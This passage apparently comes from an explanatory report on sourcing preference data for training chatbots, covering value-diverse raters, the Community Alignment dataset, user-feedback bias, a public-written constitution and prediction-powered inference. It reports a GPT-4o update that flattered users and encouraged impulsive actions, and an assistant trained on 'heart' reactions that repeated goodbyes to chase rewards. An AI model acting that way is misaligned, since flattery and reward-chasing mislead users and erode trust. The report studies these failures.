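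To see whether this affects training, the team took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o play a rater who always prefers one kind of value. They trained models on its choices and measured how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's on that value. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after fine-tuning on the chosen answers and then DPO, where a win rate of 50% means that training had no effect.

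| Value the rater wanted | Ordinary answers, one model | Ordinary answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The middle column uses PRISM's original answers. Drawing on 21 models helped much less than asking one model for variety, because the 21 models mostly share an outlook. Fine-tuning alone and GRPO showed broadly the same pattern. Putting ten examples in the prompt was less reliable. For survival values, this model's win rate stayed below 50% even with varied answers.

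GPT-4o was both the rater and the judge. This makes the failures with ordinary answers more convincing, because the models couldn't learn even the judge's consistent preference. The success of varied answers is weaker evidence about real people, because their judgments are inconsistent and they care about many things these two scales don't measure.

Asking for variety also has drawbacks. Movva and colleagues found that raters rejected answers about sustainability as irrelevant to the question, and a request for diverse values may produce many such answers. Varied candidates also differ more from what the model normally writes, and Oko and colleagues linked this mismatch to larger losses in RLHF. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers before DPO, as the Meta team did, should reduce the mismatch.

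### The Community Alignment dataset

Community Alignment uses varied answers and contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. In the first turn of each conversation, participants chose among three varied answers and one ordinary one. In later turns, they wrote their own prompts and all four answers were varied. The median participant completed 26 conversations, and participants explained their choices in writing for 44% of comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so developers can see how opinion divides on a single question.

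The team wanted to match each country's users of generative AI on age, gender, ethnicity and education, but recruitment fell short even with a detailed plan and pay of $28 to $90 an hour. In India, 69% of participants were men and only 4% were 55 or older. Older participants struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Only 8% of the American participants had no education beyond secondary school. Everyone also had to know some English, because the instructions were in English, as were the explanations the vendor's staff checked.

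A second round of recruitment and a selection algorithm produced a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education. The same researchers had obtained a nationally representative sample for their survey of 20 multiple-choice questions. Answering those questions takes far less effort than holding dozens of conversations with training and attention checks, and fewer people who are short of time or uneasy with computers complete the longer task.

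### Feedback from people using the product

People who use a finished chatbot are the target population, and they judge answers to their own questions, but they rarely give feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for programmers over nine weeks. The users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of some 36,000 turns.

Users who click feedback buttons may differ from those who don't. Suppose that 80% of answers satisfy the user, that 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and that 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Out of 10,000 answers, 80 get a thumbs-up and 200 a thumbs-down, so only 29% of the clicks are positive. The developer would see the same counts if only half the answers satisfied the user, 1.6% of satisfied users clicked thumbs-up and 4% of dissatisfied users clicked thumbs-down, so collecting more clicks would not help the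 developer tell the two cases apart.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated such clicks on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The plain average of the clicks missed true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that grouped conversations by topic missed by 4 to 13 points when it started from rough knowledge of how often people respond, and by 22 to 33 without it. Morandi and Viswanathan believe that a developer can get the necessary figures from the feedback channel itself. The 80 and 200 clicks above are a reason to doubt this, since they fit both cases equally well. A developer could learn the response rates by surveying randomly chosen users, including those who never click.

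Training on reactions adds another problem, because the model learns to produce whatever attracts them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried this on Meta's AI assistant. Users mark about 0.1% of messages with a heart, especially in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then released three versions, each answering at least a million prompts.

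| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million answers. It doesn't show how users felt about the 998,000 or more answers that got no heart. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The reward model also gave lower scores to proper refusals, much as LMArena's voters do.

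Hearts carry some information, since new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later, though people who already liked the assistant may have done both. Han and colleagues found the smaller weight a reasonable compromise.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

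Before OpenAI released the update, a small number of users had tried it and appeared to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call". The company had asked members of the target population, but their answer was misleading. A click records only a user's first reaction, and someone who asks whether to quit their job may welcome an enthusiastic yes and regret it a month later.

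The case doesn't show how much of the damage came from the clicks, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may be difficult because, as Han and colleagues warn, long-term signals such as whether someone keeps using a product are much harder to predict from individual answers.

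### Principles written by a public panel

A developer can ask the public what principles a model should follow instead of asking them to rate its answers. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, uses written principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". An AI model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, which produces preference data that would otherwise come from raters. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public propose the principles.

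The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and region. Their survey company could not supply data on race. They screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

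To choose among them, the researchers used software that divides participants into groups with similar voting records. It found two. The score for a statement s is the product, over the groups g, of the chance that a member agrees:

score(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s)

A statement with 95% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.76, while one with 98% and 70% scores 0.69. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the first would pass and the second would fail, although a large majority supports both. The researchers set the cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

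*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The product protects both voting groups, since a statement can't pass unless at least 72% of each group agrees, but it doesn't protect a smaller minority. If 5% of the public objected to a statement for religious reasons and were spread across both groups, their votes would hardly affect the score. Statements that split the two groups also fail, whichever group is larger, so the constitution gives the least guidance on heavily disputed questions. Huang and colleagues left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

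"Collective Constitutional AI" compared two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the two constitutions were the same, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, and human raters noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

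On political surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less like Americans' answers, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give opinions more often. That could be what the participants wanted, since people with strong political views may still prefer a chatbot that stays out of politics. A developer who wants a model to resemble the public needs different data from one who wants it to behave as the public would like.

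The study did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted a year later that nobody had yet investigated this. The public wrote the word "respectful", but which answers counted as respectful still depended on an AI model's judgement rather than the public's.

### Correcting a large proxy sample with a small target sample

Judgements from the target population are expensive, while a reward model trained on contractors can score a million answers cheaply. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a few real labels with many predictions. The result is valid however bad the predictions are, though better ones make it more precise. For an average, the estimate is

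estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Here f is the proxy, such as the contractors' reward model. The first term is f's average prediction over a large number N of unlabelled inputs from the target population. The second is f's average error on n inputs for which people in that population supplied the true label y.

Suppose that a developer wants to know how often users would prefer a new assistant to the old one. The proxy compares the two on 100,000 customer prompts and favours the new one on 76% of them. The developer also draws 400 customer prompts at random and has a randomly chosen user judge each one:

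| | User prefers new | User prefers old |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy predicts new | 176 | 120 |
| Proxy predicts old | 8 | 96 |

On these 400 prompts, the proxy favoured the new assistant 74% of the time and users favoured it 46% of the time, so the average error is −0.28. The estimate is 0.76 − 0.28 = 0.48. Users are therefore about evenly divided, although the proxy had made the new assistant look like a clear improvement.

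The correction removes the bias, but here the estimate is barely more precise than one from the 400 users' judgements alone, with a standard error of 2.46 percentage points compared with 2.49. With a worse proxy, it could be less precise. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying every prediction, in both terms, by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the proxy, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. In the example, the best value is about 0.52, which lowers the standard error to 2.22 points.

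*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of real labels that would give the same precision without a proxy. When N is very large and λ has its best value, this is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy's predictions and the users' judgements. In the example ρ is 0.46, so 400 labels are worth about 505. With a correlation of 0.9 they would be worth about 2,100. The size of the bias doesn't appear in the formula. A proxy that overrated every answer by the same amount would be just as useful as an unbiased one, because the correction would remove the difference exactly. What matters is whether the proxy knows on *which* prompts users will prefer the new assistant.

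Real proxies may add little. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) combined 100 to 500 human preference labels with 1,000 or 2,000 AI-generated ones. The AI's preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and the method with λ improved the estimates only slightly. A version that first identified the comparisons where AI and human preferences tend to agree did significantly better.

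The 400 users must be a random sample of the target population. If they are the users who like to click thumbs-down, the formula will correct the proxy towards their views and give a misleadingly small error. The developer also can't train the proxy on the same 400 labels, because it would then look more accurate than it is. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) avoids wasting labels by splitting the sample into parts and using each part to check a proxy trained on the others.

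*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes asking more people from the demographic groups whose ratings an AI model predicts worst, then weighting the answers to correct for the oversampling. Prompted models predicted Black women's ratings of offensiveness especially badly, so a developer following this advice would recruit more Black women for that task and rely more on the model's predictions for other groups.

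### How much target data is enough

A small random sample is enough to detect a large gap. If the proxy estimate of a share is 76% and the true share is 48%, an estimate from 50 randomly chosen users has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, a quarter of the gap. For a gap of 3 points to equal even two standard errors, the sample would need about 1,100 users. A developer can therefore start with a small random sample and collect a larger one only if a small gap would matter.

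There is little direct evidence on how many judgements from the target population it takes to change a model already trained on proxy data. Sana and colleagues got better results from training on a quota-matched panel's judgements than on about ten times as many from the full pool. But they trained each model from a base Llama model on a single dataset, so none learned from the full pool first and the panel afterwards. They also tested only one panel. Mukherjee and colleagues' film-review experiment, in which a minority needed a 20% share, used simulated groups.

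In a direct test, researchers would make several copies of an assistant trained on contractors' judgements. They would train some copies further on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 judgements from randomly chosen users, and others on the same number of extra judgements from the original contractors. Different users would then compare the results. Without the copies trained on extra contractor judgements, an improvement could be due to the amount of added data rather than its source.
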